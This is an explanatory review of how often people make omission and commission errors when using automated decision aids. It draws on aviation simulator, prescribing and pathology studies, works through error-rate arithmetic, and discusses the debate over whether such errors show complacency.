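# How often people make omission and commission errors with automated decision aids

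## What the two errors are and how their frequency is measured

A decision aid is an automated system that flags problems, recommends actions or names a diagnosis but leaves the final decision to a person. Examples include cockpit warning systems, drug alerts in hospital software and programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms. All of these aids are sometimes wrong, which can lead their users to make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a real problem that the aid failed to flag, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong alert, recommendation or diagnosis.

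A car's navigation system can lead to both errors. Suppose the system fails to announce the driver's exit. The road sign is in plain view, but the driver has stopped reading signs and drives past the exit, which is an omission error. Later, the system directs the driver to turn left into a one-way street, against the traffic. The driver makes the turn despite a no-entry sign at the corner, which is a commission error.

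Published rates for these errors range from a few percent to more than three quarters. Some of that spread reflects real differences between people and tasks, but much of it comes from what researchers count as an error and what they divide the error count by.

### Where the pair comes from

The distinction grew out of aviation research. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared electronic checklists with the traditional paper checklist during a simulated engine shutdown. They warned that crews who learn the aircraft's state from the checklist rather than from the aircraft's own systems gather less information and may make dangerous errors.

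Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka then built a research program around the problem, which they named automation bias. In a 1996 chapter they defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Watching the aid takes less effort than scanning every instrument, and since the aid is usually right, the shortcut usually does no harm. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) still uses the 1996 definition.

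*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a set of studies for NASA, gives the standard definitions of the two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person acts on the aid's instruction or warning without checking it against other sources, or even though those sources contradict it.

A miss counts as an omission error only if it happened because of the aid. A tired driver may miss an exit with or without a navigation system, so a count of missed exits does not show that the system contributed to them. The definition of a commission error covers both people who never checked the aid's advice and people who checked it and followed it anyway, so an error count cannot separate the two groups.

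### Alerting and recommending

Many aids have both an alerting function and a recommending function. The alerting function uses a chime, a red box or a pop-up window to signal that something needs attention. The recommending function identifies what it is or recommends what to do about it. The aid in Skitka's flight task signaled events and prescribed a response.

An alerting function can fail to warn the user of a problem, which can lead to an omission error. It can also raise a false alarm, which leads to a commission error if the user acts on it. A recommending function fails by giving wrong advice, which can lead only to a commission error.

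Reliance, the behavior that corresponds to omission errors, means not acting or searching for information when the aid is silent. Compliance, which corresponds to commission errors, means doing what the aid says when it gives an alert or advice. Neither is a fault in itself. The safeguard against both errors is verification, which means checking the aid against other available information before accepting its output or its silence.

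Recent research on AI advice uses this vocabulary differently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that studies in that field typically follow a judge-advisor framework, in which the AI gives advice and a human "judge" decides what to do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which is a commission error. When every trial comes with advice, a study can't measure omission errors, because participants never have the chance to miss a problem that the aid failed to flag.

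Errors are hard to classify when an aid explicitly labels a case "normal". If the label is wrong, the aid has both failed to flag a problem and given a wrong diagnosis. Researchers who classify errors by their consequence will call the resulting miss an omission error, while those who classify by whether the aid gave advice will call it a commission error. Either choice is defensible, but a comparison between studies has to use the same one throughout.

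Setting those labels aside, an aid can be in four states:

| | Aid gives an alert or advice | Aid is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Real problem, correctly flagged or named | No problem, nothing to flag |
| **Aid is wrong** | False alert or wrong advice: opportunity for a commission error | Real problem, no flag: opportunity for an omission error |

An opportunity is a case in the bottom row. People also make mistakes in the top row, and studies do not always distinguish these from bottom-row errors. Lyell and colleagues tested medical students on a simulated prescribing system. In 8.3% of the scenarios with a correctly working aid, the students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous drug. Lyell and colleagues list these cases as omission errors, but the cases do not fit the definition above because the aid flagged the problem.

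### Four quantities from one set of numbers

In an invented example, inspectors at a pipe factory check 1,000 welds with an aid that flags suspected cracks and recommends rejecting those welds. One hundred welds have cracks. The aid flags 90 of them and misses 10, and the inspectors pass 6 of those 10. The other 900 welds are sound. The aid wrongly flags 40 of them, and the inspectors reject 12 of those 40. A second group of equally skilled inspectors checks the same welds without the aid. Of the 50 welds the aid got wrong, this group passes 3 of the 10 cracked ones and rejects 2 of the 40 sound ones.

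Three measures of error frequency are based on the number of opportunities for error. The conditional rate is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of opportunities for that kind. The excess rate is the conditional rate minus the error rate in a no-aid control, in which either different people or the same people judge the same cases without the aid. The error count is the number of errors per thousand cases handled.

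| | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 10 | 40 |
| Errors with the aid | 6 | 12 |
| Conditional rate | 6/10 = 60% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Error rate on the same welds, no aid | 3/10 = 30% | 2/40 = 5% |
| Excess rate | 60 − 30 = 30 points | 30 − 5 = 25 points |
| Error count per 1,000 welds | 6 | 12 |

For the same inspectors on the same day, omission errors are twice as common as commission errors by conditional rate, about as common by excess rate, and half as common by error count. The conditional rate describes how vulnerable a person is to error once the aid has failed. The excess rate estimates how much of that error the aid caused. The error count is the number of errors the factory has to deal with, and it changes with how often opportunities for error arise, even if the inspectors' habits stay the same.

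None of these figures measures the aid's benefit. If unaided inspectors miss 30% of all cracks, they let 30 bad welds through, and the aid may well cut that number sharply. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that some studies only compare how well a person does with AI and alone. At this factory, such a comparison could show that the aid clearly helps without revealing either error.

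Published percentages often fall between these definitions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong algorithmic answer in 9.0% of 1,592 trials, and cadets in 3.9% of 516. These totals include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could have made a commission error. When Kahn and colleagues restricted a statistical model to wrong-advice trials, the predicted rates were 18.2% and 8.3%, roughly double the originals, although participants' behavior was the same.

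The same caution applies to the automation bias rate of about 7% reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments, a wrong AI estimate overturned an answer that the expert had earlier got right. This is closer to an error count (68 per thousand judgments) than to a rate conditional on the AI being wrong, which would be higher because the AI was right in some of the 560.

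Studies also often report the share of participants who make at least one error, which rises with the number of opportunities for error. A person with a 10% chance of error at each of six independent opportunities has a 47% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47).

### The missing control for commission errors

A simple control for omission errors is to have people do the same task without the aid, since they can still miss the crack or the exit. Skitka's group did this with students in the flight task, and those with an aid missed far more of the same events than those without one.

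Commission errors do not allow the same comparison, since without an aid there is no advice to follow. Skitka reported them without a comparison group for this reason. A raw commission rate is therefore not really comparable with an omission rate that has a baseline.

Studies usually count wrong actions without establishing whether people were following the aid. That count can include errors people would have made anyway, so it should be compared with how often unaided people make the same error. Lyell and colleagues made this comparison with 120 medical students. When the system wrongly warned against a safe drug, the students left it unprescribed in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when they had no decision support. The difference is 56.9 percentage points, so only a small part of the raw rate looks like ordinary error.

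Subtracting the control error rate lowers the omission figure more than the commission figure. Students missed a dangerous prescription in 77.8% of scenarios when the system failed to flag it, but they also missed it in 49.1% with no system, so the excess was 28.7 points. In this experiment, omission errors had the higher conditional rate, but commission errors had about twice the excess rate.

When a task has several possible wrong answers, the baseline should be the rate at which unaided people give the same wrong answer as the aid. Suppose an aid wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in a case where 10% of unaided doctors make the same mistake and another 30% make a different one. The right baseline is 10%, and subtracting the full 40% would greatly understate the aid's influence. If there are only two possible answers, such as friendly or hostile, the two rates are the same because only one answer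 can be wrong.

A different solution uses each person's own earlier answer as the control. This is what Rosbach and colleagues did, and it is common in studies of AI advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the formula for a measure called relative self-reliance:

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, answer kept) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

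Subtracting this quantity from one gives a conditional commission rate, which counts as opportunities only the cases that the person would otherwise have got right. In the factory example, suppose the same inspectors had first judged the 40 wrongly flagged welds without the aid and rejected 2, then rejected those 2 again with the aid. With the aid, they would have reversed 10 of their 38 correct judgments, or 26%.

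This method has limitations. When the first answer already agrees with the advice, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. People also change their minds for no particular reason. Estimates of tumor cells by eye are notoriously variable, and Rosbach and colleagues had no second unaided round to show how many correct answers would have changed anyway, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect inconsistency. And people who have already committed to an answer may resist the advice more than people who see the advice first, as users of many working aids do.

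### Scoring rules

Error rates depend on which responses are scored as errors, as well as on the denominator and the control. Skitka scored an omission error only if the participant made no response to an unannounced event, so any response, correct or incorrect, counted as noticing. This fits a definition of omission errors as failures to notice. If the rule had required the correct response, the omission rate would have been the same or higher, but the commission rate would not have changed, because a commission error in the same task meant doing what the aid directed.

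Lyell and colleagues accepted partial repairs, so a student who reduced a harmful dose to a safe level did not make an omission error. They also tested for both errors in the same scenario, which included one dangerous drug that the system failed to flag and one safe drug that it wrongly flagged. A student who opened the drug reference to check the false alert might also find the real problem, or might have too little attention left to notice it, so the two error rates are not independent measurements.

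Estimates on a continuous scale need a cut-off to be counted as right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumor cells as the true value, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Suppose the true value is 40%, the expert first estimates 35%, and the AI estimates 15%. A final answer of 24% would count as an error, but 26% would not, even though the expert would have moved a long way toward the bad advice.

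Researchers also use different labels for the same behavior. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compares how three published schemes classify a person who starts out wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it. In two of the schemes this is appropriate or correct reliance, and in the third it is "beneficial over-reliance".

Perhaps the most important rule concerns errors that people had no way to detect. Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking. Following a wrong recommendation in that situation may be reasonable if the source is usually right, and a study that scores it as a commission error will report a higher rate.

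## What theory predicts about the balance between the two errors

A person using a decision aid has to choose how to act both when it gives an alert and when it doesn't. Research on trust in warning systems treats these as separate choices that each depend on the aid's track record. Decision theory adds two other factors, how much time and effort checking takes and how common real problems are. Together, these factors explain why the same person can be prone to omission errors with one aid and commission errors with another.

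### Reliance and compliance as separate responses

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer defined compliance (the response to alerts) and reliance (the response to silence) in papers from 2001 and 2004. How much a person should comply depends on the share of alerts that are right (the positive predictive value), and how much they should rely on silence depends on the share of silences that are right (the negative predictive value). In the pipe factory described earlier, 90 of the 130 welds the aid flagged had cracks, so its positive predictive value was 69%. Of the 870 welds it didn't flag, 860 were sound, so its negative predictive value was 98.9%. An inspector there has good reason to trust the aid's silence more than its flags.

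Meyer's distinction leads to two predictions. If an aid often misses problems, people should rely on it less and watch the underlying data more closely, which takes attention away from their other work. If it often gives false alarms, people should comply less, either by responding slowly or by ignoring alerts (the "cry wolf" effect). More misses therefore create more opportunities for omission errors but should lower the conditional omission rate. False alarms should have the same effect on commission errors, so people should be most likely to accept the kind of error the aid makes least often.

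Designers can often choose which error an aid makes. Lowering the threshold for an alert produces fewer misses and more false alarms, even if the aid gets no better at telling problems from normal cases.

Pooled data support the basic predictions. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a meta-analysis, compared people's responses with the predictive values of the aids they used. Blind compliance, meaning following an alert without checking it, rose with the positive predictive value (regression coefficient 0.74), and blind reliance rose with the negative predictive value (0.89). People also checked less as aids improved. This decline appeared steeper for silence (−0.90) than for alerts (−0.52), but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.08). If the difference is real, better aids should shift the balance of conditional rates toward omission errors.

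### Whether the two responses are independent

If reliance and compliance were fully independent, false alarms would not affect reliance and misses would not affect compliance. Early studies with simulated drones cast doubt on the first prediction. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where pilots looked. Some pilots had no aid to monitor the aircraft's health, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was 60% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. False alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, an effect that theory expects from misses. But the early studies had little statistical power, and participants typically experienced only two or three errors of each kind.

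In a later experiment, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. One group had no aid and another had a perfect aid. The other two groups had aids that made 32 errors each, all of one kind, and the students knew in advance which kind.

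| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were right | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Students agreed with a correct alert | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with a correct silence | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with the aid's error | 35% (commission) | 5% (omission) |
| Average tracking error | 243 | 182 |

As Meyer's account predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, presumably because they were double-checking the gauge.

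Unexpectedly, false alarms seemed to make students rely less on the aid even when it was silent. The false-alarm-prone aid was always right when silent, so students could then have given the joystick their full attention. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Students with this aid still tracked much worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching a gauge they didn't need to watch. They also tracked no better than students with the miss-prone aid, who did need to watch it.

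The alerts of one aid and the silences of the other were wrong equally often, in 32 of 72 cases, yet students accepted 35% of the false alarms and only 5% of the misses. At the accuracy of unaided students, someone with no leaning toward either answer would have made roughly 6 or 7% errors of each kind. Compared with that rough baseline, the miss-prone aid caused no extra omission errors, while the false-alarm-prone aid raised the commission error rate by a little under 30 percentage points. The result is weak evidence about aids that rarely miss anything, because the miss-prone aid missed 80% of failures, the students had been warned about it, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right.

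Vigilance also led students to report failures that did not exist, in 18% of the trials in which the miss-prone aid was correctly silent. These mistakes are neither omission nor commission errors, because the aid was right, so a study that counts only those two kinds will leave them out.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alarms might reduce reliance. Frequent alerts may be distracting. People may also keep glancing at the gauge to get a head start on the next alert, although the slow responses count against this explanation. Finally, false alarms may be more noticeable than misses, because a person who checks a false alarm sees the error at once, while a miss may go undetected. False alarms could therefore damage trust in the aid as a whole.

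In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored a simulated drone with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid, as Meyer's account predicts. Trust fell by a similar amount with both.

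This finding supports the view that people respond differently to the two kinds of error, but it does not show that the two responses are fully independent. The miss-prone aid would still have the lower reliance rate if false alarms reduced reliance a little and misses reduced it a lot. The similar loss of trust also suggests that people form a general opinion of the aid alongside the two specific responses. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, likewise concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two independent types of trust.

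Distrust of one machine can spread to another. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants who monitored two drones at once trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable.

This evidence suggests that reliance and compliance are distinct but connected. Misses mainly reduce reliance, while false alarms reduce compliance and, at least when they are conspicuous, also reduce reliance somewhat. An aid with many false alarms may therefore protect its users from omission errors, both because it misses fewer events and because it keeps them looking at the data, but their other work suffers as a result.

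### When a check is worth making

Trust research describes how people respond to an aid's errors. Whether they respond sensibly is a question about costs, and a simple rule captures the main point. A person should verify the aid's output, or its silence, when

chance that the aid is wrong × loss avoided by catching the error > cost of checking

If checking an alert takes one minute and acting on a false alert wastes 20 minutes, checking saves time on average when more than 1 in 20 alerts are false. If the check catches only half of the false alerts, it prevents only half of the wasted time, so the threshold rises to 1 in 10.

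The rule applies to alerts and silence alike, but the quantities usually differ. Checking an alert can be quick because the alert shows where to look and often what to look for, while checking silence may mean searching the whole case. However, missing a real problem often does more harm than responding to a false one, which gives people more reason to check when the aid is silent.

People do not necessarily follow the checking rule. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes SEEV, a model of visual attention that predicts how likely a person is to look at a given display. The likelihood rises with the display's salience, the expectancy that something will happen there and the value of the task it serves, and falls with the effort of looking. Expectancy, value and effort correspond roughly to the three terms of the rule, but salience has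 no counterpart in it. Because a flashing alert attracts attention whether or not it is worth checking, and silence attracts none, the model gives a reason to expect people to check less than the rule recommends when the aid is silent.

According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and give its errors too much weight. That would lead to too much checking. But people also often use flawed aids anyway to save mental effort for other tasks, according to the same paper.

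It is hard to estimate the risk of failure for an aid that has never failed. An aid that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 independent cases in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A hundred correct answers therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of a few percent, and whether a person can safely stop checking depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### How the number of real problems changes the balance

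The chance that an aid is wrong depends partly on how common problems are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases have a problem, and an aid catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of the cases that have none. The aid catches 9 problems, misses 1, and falsely flags 99 of the other 990 cases.

The aid does not flag 892 cases, and finding the one missed problem among them could take up to 892 checks. It flags 108 cases, and checking them all would catch all 99 false flags. If every check takes the same effort, checking the unflagged cases is worthwhile only when missing a problem is worse than doing 892 checks. Checking the flagged cases is worthwhile when acting on a false flag is worse than doing about 1.1 checks.

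People who follow this logic will have a high conditional omission rate and a low conditional commission rate. If they miss 60% of the unflagged problems and follow 10% of the false flags, they will make an average of 0.6 omission errors and 9.9 commission errors per 1,000 cases. Commission errors will then outnumber omission errors by more than 16 to 1, even though the conditional omission rate is six times the conditional commission rate.

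Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 cases have a problem, while the aid and the two conditional rates stay the same.

| | 10 problems in 1,000 cases | 500 problems in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the aid misses | 1 | 50 |
| False flags | 99 | 50 |
| Silent cases per missed problem | 892 | 10 |
| Flagged cases per false flag | 1.1 | 10 |
| Omission errors (60% of missed problems) | 0.6 | 30 |
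| Commission errors (10% of false flags) | 9.9 | 5 |

Omission errors now outnumber commission errors by 6 to 1, although neither the aid nor its users have changed. The general relationship is

omission errors ÷ commission errors = (problems ÷ cases without a problem) × (aid's miss rate ÷ aid's false-flag rate) × (conditional omission rate ÷ conditional commission rate)

In this example, the two error counts are equal when about 143 of the 1,000 cases have a problem. Commission errors are more common below that number, and omission errors are more common above it.

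In practice, the conditional rates would probably also change. People soon learn to doubt flags when 92% of them are false, but they have more reason to follow flags without checking when only 10% are false, as in the second column. If they followed half of the false flags in that column instead of a tenth, they would make 25 commission errors, nearly as many as the 30 omission errors.

The arithmetic also limits how well laboratory results apply to workplaces. Dixon and colleagues put a failure in half of their trials, which gave them plenty of errors to analyze. Their error counts would be badly misleading for a screening program in which 1 case in 100 has a problem. The conditional error rates might be misleading too, since people who rarely see a problem have less reason to look for one.

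Counting errors gives each one equal weight. In the first column, omission errors would do as much total harm as commission errors if each omission were 16.5 times as harmful as a commission error (9.9 ÷ 0.6). A missed cancer could plausibly be that much more harmful than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

### Whether errors are evidence of complacency

Researchers often attribute omission errors to complacency, which Wickens describes as a failure to monitor an otherwise reliable system. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this inference in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator cannot watch several instruments at once, and the best strategy is to look only rarely at one that almost never fails. Even an operator who follows that strategy perfectly will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki complained that the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals",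 as quoted in Aerossurance's article *Complacency*.

This objection is strong in the example of 1,000 cases with 10 problems. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed problem takes 500 minutes to repair. Searching the 892 silent cases would take 892 minutes and save 500, so it is best never to search them. A person who follows this policy has a conditional omission rate of 100%. A colleague who searches a random half of the silent cases has an expected rate of 50% and looks more careful, but spends 446 minutes to save an average of 250. If a missed problem took 5,000 minutes to repair, never searching would be a serious mistake, but the omission rate would still be 100%.

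By the same reasoning, commission errors can be excusable when nearly all alerts are right and checking takes a lot of time or effort. But some people follow the aid's advice even after seeing the evidence against it, and the difficulty of checking doesn't excuse their errors because they have already checked.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They accepted that missed failures alone do not prove complacency and argued that researchers should compare how much people check with how much they ought to check. They pointed to experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which researchers record which readings people open before accepting the aid's diagnosis.

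This reply is right about method, because a record of checks can reveal insufficient checking even when the aid is right and no error follows. It can also distinguish people who never looked from people who looked and misread what they saw.

The reply is less successful at supplying the standard. The benchmark in AutoCAMS is the set of readings a person needs to verify a diagnosis completely. Someone who doesn't check them all has accepted the diagnosis without full verification, but full verification may not have been worth the time. The benchmark is a fair test of complacency if the instructions require people to verify every diagnosis, or if checks are so quick and errors so harmful that the checking rule would require full verification. Moray and Inagaki's objection still holds when people have other urgent work and the aid seldom fails.

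Some researchers have modeled what people give up by checking automation, and their results support the objection. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applying the model to earlier data showed that people with consistently reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that growing complacency explained their poor monitoring.

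Schuler reached a similar conclusion with a task in which people searched images for threats while also tracking a moving target. Over the session, their use of the aid moved toward a calculated optimum. In follow-up work, some of the participants' detection errors resulted from a reasonable trade-off, because they accepted less accurate threat detection in order to give more attention to tracking and improve their overall performance.

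Even a standard that weighs the harm from errors against the effort of checking depends on its assumptions. In the sampling model, the best monitoring strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the simple checking rule operators should check less as reliability rises. The same operator could therefore count as complacent under one standard and efficient under the other. In a laboratory, researchers can reduce this disagreement by assigning points to errors, checks and competing tasks. In a hospital or a cockpit, people rarely know the aid's failure rate on the cases in front of them, and they may disagree about how much harm a missed problem does, so showing that someone was complacent there takes much more evidence than a high omission rate.

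## Flight simulator experiments with both kinds of error

In a flight simulator, researchers can set the number of failures in advance and keep the other instruments accurate, so participants can catch the aid's mistakes by checking those instruments. Skitka and Mosier's group did this with students, and also tested professional pilots in more realistic flights. In all three of the group's studies with figures for both errors, commission errors had the higher conditional rate. This is surprising because, in the student task, checking whether an instruction was wrong was much easier than checking whether the aid had missed something.

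### The W/PANES task

The students flew W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), a program that NASA's Ames Research Center developed to imitate the monitoring and tracking work of flying an airliner. The screen has four quadrants:

- **Tracking (upper right).** The student uses a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a drifting circle. This job never stops and takes the most attention.
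- **Waypoints (lower right).** A pink square moves across a map past red and blue triangles. Each time it touches one, the student presses the button for that color, as if radioing a position.
- **Gauges (lower left).** Four gauges have red zones at the top and bottom. If one enters a red zone, the student presses its button, and if three do so at once, the student presses a reset button. After 10 seconds without a response, the gauge returns to normal and the chance is gone.
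- **Monitoring aid (upper left).** Messages announce events and recommend a response.

Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds. The trials contained 100 events: 56 with a single gauge, 22 with three gauges and 22 waypoints. Half of the students had an automated aid. It handled 88 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong directive on the other six. Each type of event had two failures of each kind. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

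Wrong directives were easier to catch than missed events. A student could catch a wrong directive with one glance at the gauge or waypoint in the message. The aid missed an event about once every 11 minutes on average, and to catch it a student had to be watching the right part of the screen during the few seconds when the event was visible. Under the checking rule from the previous section, students had much more reason to check the messages than to search for events when the aid was silent, so they should have made fewer commission errors than omission errors.

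### What the 80 students did

On average, students with the automated aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce (41%). Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six events (3%), so the excess omission rate was about 38 percentage points. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%).

All but one of the 39 students with the aid made at least one commission error by following a wrong directive, and nine followed all six. Six opportunities give only a rough estimate of each student's error rate, but the group average of 3.92 errors is fairly precise, with a margin of roughly half an error either way based on the spread between students.

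The aid still helped overall, as the average number of correct responses shows:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 (inferred) |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka gives no figure for the inferred cell, but it can be worked out from the other numbers in the column. Students without the aid must have received full marks, or nearly full marks, on the six events where the other group saw a wrong directive. They may have made no mistakes there, or the scoring may have credited them automatically because they had no directive to follow. The figure therefore can't replace a proper control for commission errors, although it gives no evidence that students often pressed the wrong button without prompting.

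*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version of the experiment, emphasizes that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This was true on the 12 events the aid got wrong, where it lowered the success rate from about 98% to 47%. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, because it was right on the other 88 and raised the success rate on those from 82% to 94%. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gains and losses would cancel out once it was wrong on about one event in five. They would probably trust a worse aid less, though, which would change that break-even rate.

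The score also weights every event equally, so an aid that improved it could still do more harm than good in an aircraft if it failed on the events that matter most.

Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events for students who had the aid, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which makes their accuracy 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which is based partly on an interview with Skitka, gives the omission rate as 41%, consistent with that average.

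### Why students followed directives they could have checked

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They believed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure for each was 94%. Blind faith in the aid is therefore not a good explanation for their errors, since people who expect nearly one directive in five to be wrong have a strong reason to check the gauge first.

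Students' beliefs about the aid's purpose seem to have mattered more. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Skitka connects this to social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a job with others. On this account, a student can doubt the aid and still consider it responsible for watching the gauges.

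Skitka also concludes that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and finds this hard to reconcile with the other results. But the labels in the correlation table refer to how often students thought the aid had failed, and higher estimates went with fewer errors (−0.35 for omission and −0.44 for commission, using the estimates of wrong directives). If the labels are right, the more suspicious students did better, and this no longer conflicts with the other results. Suspicion may not have prevented errors, though, because students who happened to catch more of the aid's mistakes would naturally have remembered more of them.

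The task may have encouraged commission errors. Messages gave participants a response to follow while they were busy with demanding tracking work, and following it was right 94% of the time. A wrong button press had no serious consequences in the task. Skitka also scored omission errors leniently, accepting any response to an event, which may have widened the gap between the omission rate (41%) and the commission rate (65%).

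Students with the aid tracked no more accurately than students without it, and the two groups rated the task as equally difficult. This makes it harder to defend the aided students' errors as the result of a sensible trade-off, since the attention they saved on the gauges did not visibly improve anything else.

### A second person and three kinds of training

Airliners have two pilots, so a natural remedy is to have a second person watch for errors. Skitka's next experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped monitor the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

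On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors (31%) and 3.25 commission errors (54%) out of six opportunities for each. Pairs did no better than students working alone on either measure, although two people monitoring independently, each with a 31% chance of missing an event, would both miss it only about 10% of the time. Social loafing could explain why the second person didn't help, but so could the multiplication problems, which took the co-pilot's eyes off the screen, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

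The researchers also varied the instructions. They told one group that it could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that it had to. They told a third group that it had to verify the directives too, and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews in each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

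| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Must verify, plus explanation of the two errors | 2.59 | 43% |

None of the training reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick confirm this in their 2000 journal article on the crew study, and report that training about automation bias did reduce commission errors. The "Verify" prompt had no effect on either kind of error.

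The evidence for the training effect is weaker than the paper's test statistic implies. Skitka reports F = 12.80, where a larger F means that the differences between groups are harder to explain by chance. A rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with 32 crews per group, gives about 3.8. That is still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), so explaining the errors probably did work better than the ordinary instructions. Skitka also reports a real difference between the second and third groups, but the gap of 0.72 errors is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so on these numbers it could easily be chance. It is still unclear whether people need to hear about the errors or only need a firm order to verify.

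Training may have reduced only commission errors because a single check at the right time can prevent them. When a message appears, the trained student remembers to look at the gauge. Nothing prompts a check before an omission error, so avoiding one takes steady monitoring for the whole session, and knowing about the problem does not increase a student's capacity for attention. In related studies with written scenarios, Skitka gave students both sources of information and stated how reliable each was, and the students generally followed the more reliable one. This also suggests that students in the flight task often failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and trusting the aid instead.

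This explanation does not easily account for the failure of the "Verify" prompt, because a prompt at the right moment should help a forgetful student. Perhaps the students stopped noticing it. It appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it did not indicate which ones to doubt.

The commission error rate was nearly the same in the two student experiments, at 65% in the first and 64% for crews with the ordinary instructions in the second. The omission error rate fell from 41% to 31%. The second experiment's sessions had four trials instead of eight but still contained six events that the aid missed, so the aid may have missed a larger share of events. Meyer's account of reliance predicts that people watch the instruments more closely in that case. The drop could also be due to different samples of students.

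### Pilots and the wrong engine

Unlike students in laboratory experiments, pilots have trained for years to handle engine failures. In a simulation that Mosier, Palmer and Degani reported in 1992, crews had to work out which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. Seventy-five percent of crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist.

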